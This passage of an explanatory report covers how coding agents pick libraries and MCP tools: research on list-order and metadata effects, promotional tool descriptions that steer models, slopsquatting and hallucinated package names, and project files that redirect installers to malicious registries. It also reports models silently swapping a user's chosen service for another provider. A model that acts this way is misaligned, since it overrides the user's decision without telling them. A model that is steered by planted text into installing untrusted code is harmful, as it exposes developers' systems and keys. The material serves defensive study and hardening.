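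The evidence for this procedure is indirect. Twist and colleagues tried a version of it for programming languages, asking two of the older models to list the best languages before writing code. The model's top recommendation became its most-used language in 8 of 10 cases, up from 3 of 10. But asking the models to think step by step also gave 8 of 10, so the benefit may come from any reasoning before the choice. Many current models already reason before they write code, so they may gain less. The test also measured whether models followed their own recommendations, which could still be bad. Lulla and Zhang plan to give agents a tool for searching PyPI and npm, but they will measure whether it makes agents use libraries more often, and they haven't reported results.

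Even if listing candidates doesn't change the choice, the written reason gives a human reviewer something to check. Reviewers can have the same bias as the model. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) counted 89 actions in which developers working with a model favoured what they already knew. The developers later reversed only 25. A reviewer who sees "pandas" in a manifest may approve it out of habit, but may notice if the stated reason for choosing it is wrong.

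Suppose a retailer wants a program that summarises a 30-gigabyte CSV file of sales every night, on a server with 8 gigabytes of memory. The agent writes three requirements for the library: it must handle a file larger than memory, it must group sales by shop and join them to a list of products, and it must let analysts who know Python but not SQL add new summaries.

The model's first suggestion is pandas. A search for ways to process large CSV files adds Polars and DuckDB, a database that runs inside the program. By default, pandas loads the whole file into memory. It can read the file in pieces, but the program then has to combine the results, which is easy for totals and much harder for medians. Polars can read only the columns used in a summary and work through the rows in batches. DuckDB can also handle the file, but its users mostly write SQL.

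Polars looks like the best fit, although it probably appears far less in the model's training data. So the agent opens the current Polars documentation and starts from one of its examples. It runs a summary on the first 100,000 rows and compares the result with a plain Python calculation. Then it runs the summary on the whole file and monitors the program's memory use, since a summary that needs too much data at once could still exceed the limit.

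If the test succeeds, the agent can tell the developer that it chose Polars because the file is larger than memory, that pandas would need extra code to combine partial results, and that DuckDB would require SQL. If the file were only 50 megabytes and the project already used pandas, the agent should use pandas and skip the search.

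## How descriptions, list order and commercial ties sway the choice

An agent that compares pandas with Polars can read the documentation and run both libraries. When it chooses among tools from MCP servers, it usually has much less information. The harness gives the model a list in which each entry contains the server's name, the tool's name, a description and the parameters (the inputs the tool accepts). The model doesn't see the code that will run. Since the tool's publisher writes the entry, the model chooses partly on the publisher's wording.

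Entries for similar tools can look quite different. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) examined metadata for 367,174 MCP tools and found 169 called `send_email`, with 78 different sets of parameters. Some of the differences are only in naming, such as whether the address field is `to` or `recipient_id`.

### Changing one field at a time

Li and colleagues tested whether such details affect a model's choice by giving five models requests for five tasks, such as sending an email or opening a pull request, in August and September 2026. The models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. In the main comparisons, each trial offered two, three or five tools that could all do the job and that differed in one field. The researchers also rotated the list, because models may favour whichever tool comes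 first.

They separated the effect of the field from the effect of position with a conditional logit model, a standard statistical model of choices among options:

P(i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

P(i) is the probability that the language model picks the tool in position i. xᵢ is 1 if that tool has the more common version of a name or parameter, or the fuller description, and 0 otherwise. β is the advantage of that wording, and γᵢ is the advantage of position i over the last position. Each tool gets a score for its wording and position, and its chance of being picked is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the tools. Between two tools in equally good positions, the favoured wording multiplies the odds by exp(β).

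Parameters had the largest effect. Among the statistically significant results, the median size of β was 3.82 for parameters, which multiplies the odds by about 46. For server names it was 1.48, a factor of about 4. Tool names seldom made a clear difference. Descriptions that explained the parameters helped in 21 of 30 combinations of model and request type. In the email task, a fuller description helped three of the models when few rivals had one, but not when most did.

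A single word can also matter a lot in the email task. Each result below comes from a choice between two otherwise identical tools.

| Change to one of the two tools | How often models picked the changed tool |
|---|---|
| `to` renamed `recipient_id` | 1–10% |
| `to` renamed `recipient_id`, with the same field descriptions on both tools | 40–50% |
| `to` renamed `receiver` | 35–51% |
| Optional `cc` field added; request doesn't mention CC | 45–63% |
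| Optional `cc` field added; request asks for CC | 100% |
| `cc` added and `to` renamed `recipient_id`; request asks for CC | 53–67% for three models |

Some of these effects of metadata are sensible rather than biased, because models seem to use parameters as evidence of whether a tool fits the request. The name `recipient_id` suggests an internal identifier, so a model that has only an email address has some reason to avoid the tool. The word "receiver" deterred models much less, although it never appeared in the requests either. Adding a description of the `recipient_id` field removed most of the doubt and therefore most of the effect. Models also had a weaker preference for separate fields for a repository's owner and name when the request gave both as a single path.

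The last CC result is harder to defend. Only one tool could CC the second person, as the user had asked, yet three models chose the other tool in a third to almost half of the trials because of a field's name. An agent should look for the field's documentation before rejecting the only tool that can do the job.

List order mattered most when the tools were nearly the same. When two tools for placing orders differed only in tool name or server name, all five models chose the first one listed in 92% to 100% of trials. This does no harm if the tools are equivalent. But Claude chose the first tool every time even when the second had the fuller description, so position can outweigh information that might help the agent use a tool correctly.

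The models in these experiments had reasoning turned off or set to a minimum, and they never ran the tools. A coding agent that reasons, tries a call and reads the error message may recover from a bad first choice, but it has little reason to try another tool if the first one works.

### Praise in the description

Li and colleagues used wording already found in MCP tools, but a publisher who wants more users can also rewrite a tool's description to attract models. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of identical functions and edited one description in each pair. They ran every pair in both orders because GPT-4.1 correctly used the first of two identical tools in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

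GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used a function more than seven times as often as an otherwise identical one when one added sentence described it as the most effective for the purpose and instructed the model to call it whenever possible. Combining several edits, including a longer description, a usage example and the words "Trusted by OpenAI", raised the ratio to about 12 for GPT-4.1 and 11 for Qwen.

Adding the sentence "This function is actively maintained" to a tool's description led GPT-4.1 to use the tool in 79.7% of cases, against 18.6% for the original. Active maintenance is a good reason to prefer a tool, which is why a false claim of it works so well. Reasoning before answering didn't protect the models. Of the ten that Faghih and colleagues tested, o4-mini, a reasoning model, was the most easily swayed by a tool's claim to be the most effective. All ten are now old and most were small,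 so current models may be less swayed by such claims.

The researchers doubt that training models to resist particular phrases will solve the problem, because a tool's description need not match what the tool does. They propose giving agents a record of how each tool has behaved in past use, collected through a trusted third party or a decentralised system. For a library, an agent can already check part of this record by using release dates in the registry to see whether anyone maintains it, instead of relying on the description.

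A malicious agent skill can also steer the choice of package. The risk is greater than with a tool description because an agent loads a skill to follow its instructions. If a skill names a package to install, the agent should treat that package as a candidate and check it like any other.

### Equivalent services and a random draw

*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested how unevenly seven models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3.2, choose between options when they have no good reason to prefer any of them. The study used ten groups of five interchangeable online services, for jobs such as translation or weather forecasting, with 100 requests for each group. It rotated each list so that every service appeared first once per request.

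Their measure is the total variation distance from an even split, which adds up how far each service's share is from one fifth and halves the total. The result is the fraction of choices that would have to change to make the shares equal. A model that always picks the same service scores 0.8. The researchers averaged this score with the same measure for list positions, and the models' averages were between 0.25 and 0.38.

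Those averages are high for this measure. The most biased models in the test came close to 0.4, the score for complete fixation on one service or one position. A model that always picks the same service uses every position equally often as the list rotates, so it scores 0.8 on services and 0 on positions, for an average of 0.4. A model that always picks the first entry also averages 0.4.

Blankenstein and colleagues propose a remedy in which a small model selects the services that can handle the request and a program then picks one of them at random. This cut GPT-4.1 mini's combined score from 0.380 to 0.094. In a separate test of the selection step, 99.6% of the services the small model kept were suitable, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones.

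A random draw is reasonable for weather services that return the same forecast at the same price, but libraries usually differ in licence, maintainers and the other packages they bring in, and a random choice ignores those differences. It could also give two projects in the same company different libraries for the same job, and a publisher could improve its odds by listing one tool under several names. For libraries, an agent can keep the first step, then shuffle the remaining candidates so that none gains from its position, and compare them against the requirements.

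### When the model changes the user's service

Provider bias is a systematic preference for particular companies' services when nothing in the task calls for them. An early study of it began when one of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix some missing variables in a program that used the speech recognition software Dragonfly. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google's speech recognition instead, while GPT-3.5 just fixed the bug.

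Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, then wrote 17,014 prompts covering 30 uses of outside services, such as sending email or hosting a website. The seven models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so their figures are best read as history. When the prompt contained no code and the model had a free choice, the researchers measured concentration with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. Sort the n providers from least used to most used, and let xᵢ be the number of times the model used provider i:

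G = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σᵢ xᵢ)

The index is 0 if the model uses every provider equally often, and it approaches 1 as one of many providers gets nearly all the use. Suppose a model uses four providers 2, 3, 5 and 90 times. The multipliers (2i − n − 1) are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the top of the fraction is −6 − 3 + 5 + 270 = 266. The bottom is 4 × 100 = 400, so the index is 266/400 = 0.665. With four providers it can't exceed 0.75, so this is a very uneven split.

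Across models and uses, the median was 0.80. For speech recognition, DeepSeek-V2.5 reached 0.94 and used Google's services in 98.6% of its responses. The index also depends on how many providers the researchers count. For each purpose, they included every provider that any of the models had used, even when scoring a model that never used it. If the other models had used six more providers, the example above would score 0.866 without any change in the model's choices. The index also doesn't measure whether the favourite was the best option.

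Popularity explains only part of the preference. In a market report that Zhang and colleagues cite, Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft 23%. Amazon's services appeared in more than 30% of the models' code for cloud hosting, while Microsoft's appeared in 2%. The researchers couldn't see the training data, so the cause is unknown.

The other prompts included code that already used a particular service. Models replaced that service in 11,582 of 571,057 responses, or 2.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so most often, at 3.9%. Replacements were most common in translation and debugging, and rare (0.3%) when the model only had to add a feature or a unit test.

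Some of the replacements may have been unavoidable, because the translation task was to turn Python into Java and a Python library may have no Java version. The researchers also identified services from the code, so their count may include replacements that a model explained in its reply. Still, in a small human study, 87% of participants didn't notice the change and would have accepted the code. A 2% rate of unrequested replacements is also high, given how much code agents now write.

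On a set of prompts that deliberately included many known replacements, the models changed the service in about 30% of responses on average. Telling them to keep the named service reduced this to about 10%, but asking them to be fair and objective raised it to about 44%. A developer who wants to keep a service should therefore name it in the project's instructions, since a general appeal to fairness may make replacement more likely.

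### Owners, sponsors and vendors

Several companies that make coding agents now own, or have agreed to buy, tools that those agents might recommend. In December 2025, Anthropic announced it was acquiring Bun, which runs JavaScript programs and installs their packages. Anthropic said Bun would stay open source and promised to invest in making it the tool "of choice" for JavaScript developers. Anthropic also depends on Bun, because Claude Code is distributed as a Bun executable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic brings Bun in-house, the runtime powering Claude Code's $1B ARR*.

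In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a deal, subject to regulatory approval, to acquire Astral, which makes the Python package manager uv, the code checker Ruff and the type checker ty. Willison (2026), in *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, called them "increasingly load-bearing" for Python. OpenAI plans to integrate all three with Codex. Astral's founder, Marsh (2026), reported in *ty 1.0* that ty was the default type checker inside OpenAI by December. OpenAI also said in November that it would buy Pierre, whose open-source libraries for browsing files and reviewing changes were already part of the Codex app.

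These announcements prove that commercial ties exist, but they don't show that Claude recommends Bun too often or that Codex does the same with uv. A strong preference can also exist without a commercial tie. In Amplifying's survey, Claude Code almost always chose GitHub Actions, though Microsoft, not Anthropic, owns GitHub.

There is more evidence on whether Google's models favour its services than there is for any other company, but it is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues looked at 15 uses for which Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offered a service. Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred Google in eight of them, but Llama 3.1, from Meta, also preferred Google to Amazon, so Gemini's preference may not be favouritism. When models replaced a user's service, they switched to Google most often, but in only 14.9% of replacements. In the later experiment by Catal and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's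 services much more often when it worked as an agent, so its tie to Google doesn't alone determine how often it chooses them.

A better test would compare the same requests before and after an acquisition, with another company's agent as a control. Suppose, with invented figures, that Claude Code's use of Bun rose from 10% to 30% of new JavaScript projects after Anthropic bought it, while Codex's use rose from 10% to 25%. Most of Claude Code's increase would probably reflect Bun's own progress or publicity, and only the extra five points would suggest an effect of ownership. Even that effect could be unintentional. Engineers who use Bun every day may build more training tasks around it, which may make the model better at using it. The user would still get a recommendation shaped by something other than the project's needs.

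Sponsorship would be harder to detect, because a payment may leave no public record. Zhang and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate provider bias to promote a sponsor's services, but they don't report a case of it. If two tools are nearly alike, a company can steer most of the choices to a partner without retraining its model, by having the harness always list the partner's tool first. Anyone auditing an agent for favouritism should therefore examine the harness's list as well as the model.

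Vendors can influence an agent's choice from outside, and firms such as Amplifying and Armature sell them help with this. Explaining that `recipient_id` accepts an email address, or adding a working example to the documentation, makes agents more likely to choose a tool and helps them use it correctly. Unsupported praise only makes them more likely to choose it. To tell useful text from mere promotion, a publisher can ask whether the text would help an agent that had already chosen the tool.

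Text in a model's training data can also influence its later choices. Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens (word fragments) of generated articles that kept mentioning one language-detection service. The service's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. The training was unusually concentrated, since a vendor's pages would normally be a tiny part of a model's training data and the developer might filter them out. But the experiment makes it plausible that a vendor who publishes huge numbers of articles about its product could gain some advantage with later models, and small preferences can add up when many agents share them.

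### What should leave the choice unchanged

The evidence supports three requirements, regardless of a company's own rules on impartiality. Irrelevant edits should not change the agent's choice. The agent should keep a service the user has chosen unless the user agrees to replace it. It should also disclose any commercial tie between its developer and the option it recommends.

An edit is irrelevant if it changes neither what the tool does nor what the agent has good reason to believe about it. Moving a tool up the list or adding "most effective" to its description is irrelevant. Explaining a parameter is relevant because it gives the agent information it can use. A new claim about maintenance is relevant only if the agent can confirm it.

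Before an important choice, an agent can test whether list order affects its decision. It copies the facts about each candidate into a common format, leaving out the praise, then chooses twice, shuffling the candidates before each choice. If the winner changes with the order, the agent doesn't have a real preference and should say what will break the tie, such as which tool the project already uses. Running this test for every weather query would be excessive, but the harness could run it once for each kind of tool and save the result.

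Keeping the user's service is simple in the Dragonfly case. The agent should restore the missing variables and leave the speech recognition alone. If it thinks another service would be cheaper or more accurate, it can mention that separately. If a service has shut down, or code is being translated to Java and the original library doesn't exist there, the agent has to propose a replacement and explain why the old one can't stay. It shouldn't hide the substitution in a long list of changes, where most people would miss it.

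An agent needs its harness to tell it about commercial ties, because a model trained before December 2025 cannot know from its training that Anthropic bought Bun. The agent's developer knows what it owns and who pays it, so it can supply a current list of ties for the agent to check. For a new JavaScript project, Claude Code might then say that it suggests Bun because the user asked for one program to install packages and run tests, that Anthropic owns Bun, and that Node.js with a separate package manager would also work. If a project already runs well on Node.js, disclosing the tie would not justify moving the project to Bun unasked.

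## Checking that a package is the intended one and comes from the right source

After an agent chooses a library, it has to write an install command, which usually identifies the library only by name. Suppose an agent needs to extract tables from PDF files and chooses tabula-py, a Python library that programs import as `tabula`. If it runs `pip install tabula`, the installer reports no error, but Schipper (2026) found in *Slopsquatting* that this name belongs to a tool for formatting text tables, last released in 2012, whose author has no connection to PDF extraction.

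An agent therefore has to check that the name exists in the registry, that it belongs to the package the task needs, and that the installer will fetch it from a registry the project trusts. The `tabula` package exists and comes from the official Python registry, but it is the wrong package.

### How often models invent package names

A package hallucination is a model's reference to a package that doesn't exist. If nobody has registered the name, the install command fails and the agent sees the error, so there is little harm. But an attacker can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it, which is called slopsquatting. Registration on PyPI and npm is free, and a package can run code during installation, before anyone uses it.

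For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each in April 2026, half about Python and half about JavaScript, and collected 199,840 answers. A program extracted package names from the install commands and import statements. In November, Churilov checked the candidate names against the live registries, using two methods for each registry and repeating the checks at least 12 hours later. A name counted as hallucinated if no such package existed when the model wrote it, even if someone had registered it since.

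| Model | Hallucinated share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with at least one hallucinated package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

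GPT-5.4-mini has both the highest share of mentions and the lowest share of answers because it returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions.

Churilov reused the questions from a study of 2024 models by Spracklen and colleagues. In that study, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned and open-source models invented 21.7%. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.59%. The 2026 models therefore do roughly as well as the better commercial models of two years earlier. This comparison may favor the 2026 models, because Churilov's new checks removed several kinds of false alarm that the older method could have counted. By the older method, the 2026 models score between 4.6% and 6.1%, which is no clear improvement on 5.2%. Open models seem to have improved much more, but the new test included only one, DeepSeek V3.2, and smaller models run on personal computers may still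 do far worse.

The models answered from memory, without access to a registry, so these rates don't show how often a coding agent installs an invented package. An agent can look a name up first, and a failed install gives it a chance to correct itself. *Slopsquatting*, by the security vendor TrendAI, reports that agents with live web search invented about half as many names as plain models. But the researchers tested the agents on only ten tasks, chosen because plain models had done worst on them. Schipper went through a month of transcripts from his own agents and found 121 install commands with 34 distinct package names. The only name missing from the public registries was that of his own unpublished program. The transcripts come from one developer's laptop, but they suggest that invented names are uncommon in routine work.

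### Names that several models invent

Different models sometimes invent the same package name. An attacker who registers such a name could reach users of several companies' models, and a developer who asks a second model to confirm the first one's suggestion may get the same wrong answer. The November revision of Churilov's paper reports 104 names that all five models invented, while earlier versions reported 127.

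Of the 35 names that Churilov removed, 26 came from correct import statements for packages that, like python-dateutil, are imported under a different name. The earlier versions compared these import names with a list of packages and counted them as hallucinations. Five more names belonged to packages that already existed, one was an extraction error, and Churilov couldn't settle the status of three. The earlier total of 127 shared names was also wrong. The stored data contained 139, so removing 35 left 104.

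An attacker couldn't use all 104 names, because four are in a part of npm reserved for the Ember project, where outsiders can't publish. PyPI also blocks some names, and its security team said outsiders could register 41 of the Python names on the earlier list. More than half of the 104 are one character away from the name of a real package, so a simple spelling comparison would flag them.

People registered 25 of the 2,282 hallucinated names, or about 1%, within roughly six months. One package contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of 22 others, and security researchers also register such names to keep attackers from getting them, so the 1% is not a rate of attacks. The list of shared names had been public by accident during those months, yet people registered names on it no more often than other hallucinated names. The groups were small, and the comparison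 could reliably have detected only a jump to about 10%.

Package names that once hosted malware may be a greater concern. The models suggested at least 23 such names, from which the registries had already removed the malware. If a model still suggests one of these names, an attacker has a reason to try to get the name back.

### Why an existing name proves little

A registry lookup exposes an invented package name only until someone registers it. After that, the name becomes dangerous because the lookup finds a package and the installation succeeds.

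Many wrong names also belong to legitimate packages with a different purpose. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) describes a model that recommended installing `pywfm` to read files from an oscilloscope. The PyPI package with that name is a machine-learning tool from 2015.

It is hard to say how common this is. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a detector for package names in code from small models, and half of the 179 names it flagged already existed on PyPI. They conclude that about half of the models' hallucinated recommendations were existing lookalikes or squatted names. That estimate is probably too high because their program read import statements as well as install commands. Of the 90 flags on existing packages, 54 were for six names, including `pil`, `faiss` and `tabula`, that are also the correct import names of well-known libraries. For example, `import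 tabula` is fine if tabula-py is installed. The risk is that an agent will see that the module is missing and install a package with the same name as the module.

A missing registry entry doesn't prove that the model invented the name. Ember's main package supplies `@ember/service`, so programs can correctly import it even though it has no npm entry of its own. A company's internal package won't appear on a public registry either. In both cases, the agent shouldn't install the name from the public registry, but it should look for the real source before deleting the import.

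Models are especially poor at questioning a package name they are given. Dasu and colleagues asked 17 open-weight models to use packages that don't exist. The models went along with misspellings of real package names in only 14% of answers, but with correctly spelled, invented npm names in 94%. The npm figure comes from only twelve requests, and the models had no tools. Size helped little, as the five largest models still accepted invented npm names in 87% of answers. One of them described a non-existent package for cleaning up web input as a Microsoft library, which could persuade a reader not to check.

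An agent can get such names from documents as well as from users. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the invented npm package react-codeshift to a set of 47 machine-written agent skills from October 2025. By January 2026 the name had spread to 237 GitHub repositories, mostly through direct copies. The skills included instructions for agents to run the package with `npx`, which downloads a package and runs it in one step. Eriksen, who works for the security vendor Aikido, registered the name with a harmless placeholder and then saw one to four downloads a day. He attributes these to agents following the skills, though download counts don't identify who or what made the requests.

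More direct evidence comes from `llms.txt` files, which websites publish to guide language models through their documentation. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a scan of 6,214 domains by an unnamed Israeli startup. The files on 120 sites pointed to packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of these and published packages that contacted their server when run. The first contact came within an hour, and TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports such installations inside corporate networks.

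### When the setup instructions are wrong

An attacker who can edit a project's documentation doesn't need to guess which package names a model will invent. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested whether agents would notice such edits. They tested nine pairings of harness and model, using Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor with models current in June 2026. They gave each agent an ordinary request to set up a Python project and install its dependencies. The project files contained one of twelve problems, and the researchers tried one of these problems in two versions. Bagmar gives a Microsoft address, and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub makes Copilot.

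An agent passed only if it avoided or reported the problem before installing anything. Adding up the results for all nine pairings gives these totals:

| Problem in the project files | Runs in which the agent passed |
|---|---|
| Misspelled name in the manifest | 270 of 270 |
| Obvious misspelling in the README | 268 of 270 |
| Misspelling with a plausible excuse | 234 of 270 |
| Hyphen or dot missing or misplaced | 217 of 270 |
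| README and manifest give different names | 90 of 90 |
| 377 misspellings in one requirements file | 44 of 90 |
| Error message recommends an unlisted package | 90 of 90 |
| Extra registry offers a fake newer version of a public package | 55 of 90 |
| Unknown registry on the internet | 30 of 90 |
| Build file redirects the installer to another registry | 30 of 90 |
| Extra registry listed inside `requirements.txt` | 25 of 90 |
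| Unknown registry on the same computer | 17 of 90 |
| Version with a known security flaw | 0 of 270 |

Agents usually caught misspelled package names but missed most untrusted sources. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that this is because models have read many warnings about misspelled packages, while `--extra-index-url`, the option that adds a registry, appears in thousands of legitimate projects. Python's installer checks the extra registry alongside PyPI and installs the higher version, so a registry added for one internal package can also supply a replacement for a public one. In the test, the extra registry offered a fake version 99.0.0 of the testing tool pytest.

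Results differed widely between pairings, which the totals don't show. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code passed every run except those with vulnerable versions. When the source was suspect, it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked the file and found code that searched for passwords and keys. Cursor, which selected a model automatically, ran the install command with the wrong hyphen or dot in 28 of 30 runs.

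No agent refused to install a version with a known vulnerability, but Opus 4.8 named the flaw after installing the package in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. A warning after installation still helps, because a vulnerable library usually does no harm until the program uses the faulty part. It comes too late for a malicious package, however, because the attacker's code may already have run.

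None of these results involved invented package names. In a separate control, the project imported the task-scheduling library Celery without naming a package to install, and all seven models identified the correct package every time. But Celery is well known, so the control is weak evidence of how models would handle obscure packages.

### The same model in a different harness

Bagmar and Saraf also kept the model and the project the same and changed only the harness. When the unknown registry was on the same computer, Opus 4.8 passed all 10 runs in Claude Code and 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. When the unknown registry was on the internet, Sonnet 4.6 failed all 10 runs in Claude Code and passed all 10 in Copilot CLI. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, so neither harness is safer in general, and testing a model in one harness doesn't show how it will behave in another.

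The researchers attribute Claude Code's result to its pause before executing a command, and Copilot CLI's to a system prompt that warns about untrusted domains. The experiment doesn't isolate either cause, because the harnesses differ in many other ways. The pause is also a doubtful explanation because the runs were non-interactive, with nobody there to use it.

A registry on the developer's own computer is also an ambiguous test, because many developers run one legitimately. Bagmar and Saraf left this scenario out of their prompt experiments for that reason. But the package in the test contained code that collected the names of environment variables, which often hold passwords and keys, so an agent that opened the package had good reason to stop.

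### Targeted prompts and a check before installation

Security instructions helped mainly with the danger they described. The researchers gave three Codex models a project whose `requirements.txt` listed an extra registry. Without a security instruction, the models never objected to it. A general request to be careful raised the pass rate to 33%, an instruction to verify names and sources raised it to 87%, and an instruction to flag any source other than PyPI raised it to 93%. None of these instructions affected how the models handled vulnerable versions. An instruction to check every version for known flaws raised Sonnet 4.6's passes on one vulnerable package from 2 of 10 runs to all 10.

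These were small tests, with five runs for each model and instruction in the Codex experiment. The most specific wording also came close to describing the problem the researchers had planted. Still, the models could evidently make these checks but didn't unless asked. In another test, Sonnet installed a malicious package in all 10 runs, then identified it all 10 times when the user asked for a security review.

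A hook can make the checks every time, whatever the model has in mind. Bagmar and Saraf wrote one for Claude Code that intercepts `pip install` and blocks the command if any of seven checks fails:

- The name is suspiciously close to that of a popular package.
- PyPI has no package with that name.
- The package first appeared less than 30 days ago.
- The command uses an untrusted registry.
- A requirements file adds a registry that the command doesn't mention.
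- The command changes the installer's configuration file.
- The requested version has a known flaw for which a fix exists.

The hook caught 10 of the 11 scenarios it was tested on. It missed the one in which an error message recommended an unlisted package, because that package exists on PyPI and looks normal. The agents had refused that package in every run because the recommendation came from an error message and not from the project's list of dependencies. Hooks and models therefore work well together.

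The hook's result of ten out of eleven overstates how well it would do elsewhere, because its authors built it for these scenarios. Its name and source checks wrongly flagged only 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded PyPI packages, but less popular packages may cause more false alarms. As described in the paper, the hook accepts any registry address that contains a trusted name, so an untrusted address could pass by including "pypi.org". A production version should compare the complete host name. The hook also checks only install commands. Sharma and colleagues, whose own tool checks manifests, point out that agents often write a version directly into a project file, and that some files, such as GitHub Actions workflows, never involve an install command.

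### The checks in order

The harness can automate the lookups below, but the model or a person has to decide whether a package suits the task. All of the checks except the last should come before installation.

1. Establish where the name came from. A name that the model remembers, or that appears only in a README, a skill or an error message, needs more checking than one already in the project's lock file. If the project's files disagree about the name, the agent should resolve the conflict before it installs anything.

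2. Find the install name in the library's own documentation. If the agent was about to type `tabula` and the documentation says `tabula-py`, it has confused the import name with the package name and should use the documented one.

3. Look the name up in the registry that the project uses. If there is no entry, the agent should drop the install command and search again by what the code has to do. Trying similar names until one installs is the worst response, because it invites exactly the packages that attackers register. If the name could belong to an internal package, the agent should ask the developer where the company keeps it.

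4. Confirm that the entry is the intended package. Bad signs include a description of some other job and a name one character away from a much more popular one. Dates can help as well. Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, count a package as hallucinated if it first appeared after the model's training data ended, because the model can't have learned about it. An agent can apply the same test to any name it recalled from memory. A link from the library's official site to the registry entry is better evidence than a link the other way, since anyone can publish a package and link it to a famous project. If the identity remains unclear, the agent should leave the package out and tell the developer what didn't match.

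5. Work out which registry the installer will contact. The agent has to read the command, every requirements file it refers to, and the installer's configuration and environment variables. If it finds an address that the developer or company hasn't approved, it should stop and ask, even if the address is on the same computer. A README can't supply the approval, because an attacker may have edited it.

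6. Look up the exact version in a vulnerability database. If the version has a known flaw, the agent should report it and suggest a fixed release before installing. It shouldn't quietly change a version that the project has pinned, since other code may depend on it.

7. Install exactly what passed the checks, then compare the installer's record with the approved name, version and source. If they differ, the agent should stop work and tell the developer at once. Uninstalling the package isn't enough, because its code may already have run, and the developer may need to replace any passwords or keys that it could have read.

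## Weighing the evidence that a package can be trusted

Once an agent confirms that a name belongs to the package it wants, it still has to decide whether to trust the package's publishers. Most of the evidence is public, such as star counts, download figures and release dates, but an attacker can fake some of it for very little money.

### What human developers look at

*What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?* (2022) surveyed npm users, who considered documentation, downloads and stars the most important factors. Licences and tests came in the middle, and badges near the bottom. They disagreed about the value of frequent releases and commits. In interviews for *Dependency Update Strategies and Package Characteristics* (2023), 25 practitioners judged a library's support by its popularity, commit frequency and contributors. Many developers don't weigh such evidence. They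 generally take whatever does the immediate job, according to a survey cited in *Is ChatGPT a Good Software Librarian?* (2024).

These habits favour signals that a dishonest publisher can manipulate. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues, 2025) assessed how hard it would be for a project's maintainer to fake the common measures of popularity and upkeep. It concluded that faking any of the six kinds that a program can count takes medium effort at most.

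### New malware and hijacked packages

An attacker can make a new malicious package look established, or take over a reputable package and publish a malicious release. In *npm account takeovers are a growing malware trend*, the security vendor Endor Labs says takeovers made up a tiny share of npm malware in 2025 but did disproportionate damage.

A package's popularity and age help an agent avoid new malicious packages but not hijacked ones, which keep their stars, users and history. Popularity may even make a takeover more likely. The blog Adventures in Nodeland describes a campaign to trick the maintainers of several of the most popular npm packages, including Lodash and Express, into installing malicious software. An agent therefore has to check both whether the project is trustworthy and whether its maintainers intended to publish this particular release.

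### Stars

A GitHub star shows only that an account once clicked a button, and stars can be bought. Swierzy and colleagues cite a price of €0.08 for a star from a throwaway account, which GitHub usually removes within a month, and €0.80 for one that lasts. At those prices, a thousand stars would cost between €80 and €800.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) used a program called StarScout to search for bought stars among the 326 million that GitHub users gave between July 2019 and December 2024. StarScout looked for accounts that starred a single repository and did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories at about the same time. A group counted only if it had at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories, and if each repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days.

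Real users sometimes behave like this, and fake accounts also star famous projects to look genuine. So the researchers kept only repositories that gained more than 50 suspected fake stars in a single month. Those stars also had to make up over half of that month's stars and over a tenth of the repository's total. This filter reduced the number of suspected fake stars from 6.0 million to 3.81 million, given by about 301,000 accounts to 18,617 repositories.

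Nobody has a complete list of fake stars to test StarScout against. But it found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign, and 90% of the repositories it flagged had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample.

Most of the deleted repositories were named as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and the researchers infer that most of them spread malware. They also read a random sample of 299 repositories that were still online, excluding any that had trended on GitHub or had packages in a registry. Of the 299, 31% were spam or phishing, 20% were tutorials or demonstrations, and 15% were AI projects.

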